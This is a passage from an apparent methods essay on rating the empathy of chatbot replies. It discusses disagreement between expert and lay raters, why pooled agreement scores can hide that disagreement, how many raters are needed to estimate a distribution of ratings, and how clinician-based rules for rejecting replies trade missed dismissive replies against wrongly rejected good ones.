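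The simplest method is to report every score. A more ambitious one is to model each group of raters separately, predicting how clinicians would rate a response and how lay readers would. No published study appears to do this for empathy. Chi and colleagues come closest by reporting the scores of experts, lay raters and model judges side by side. If they had pooled the endorsement scores, the many lay raters would have outweighed the two experts, and readers would have seen low overall agreement but not the gap between the groups.

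In *Rolling With Resistance*, one coder differed systematically from the other two. When the coders sorted replies into four types, kappa was .11 for all three but .52 for the two whose coding was closest to the motivational interviewing manual. A pooled score would combine two fairly consistent readings and represent neither. Dropping the third coder would raise kappa, but it would be fair only if the project had already chosen the manual as its standard.

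Estimating a distribution of ratings takes many more raters than estimating an average. If 30% of people would find a reply dismissive, a developer needs about 80 raters to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. A developer can get that many ratings per reply for a few dozen test replies but not for thousands. Running one model judge 80 times is no substitute, because its ratings vary far less than people's do.

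The main practical objection to reporting the distribution of ratings is that a developer must eventually release the model or hold it back, and a distribution doesn't determine which. But averaging also involves a choice, made in advance, to let one person's enthusiasm cancel another's strong objection. With separate scores, the developer can choose a decision rule openly.

For example, suppose three clinicians check replies for dismissiveness, and each independently catches 60% of the dismissive replies and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If the developer rejects a reply only when at least two of them object, it will reject 65% of the dismissive replies and fewer than 1% of the good ones. If one objection is enough, it will reject 94% of the dismissive replies and 14% of the good ones. A service for people in crisis might accept losing that many good replies, but a general chatbot might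 not, because its users face less danger from a dismissive reply.
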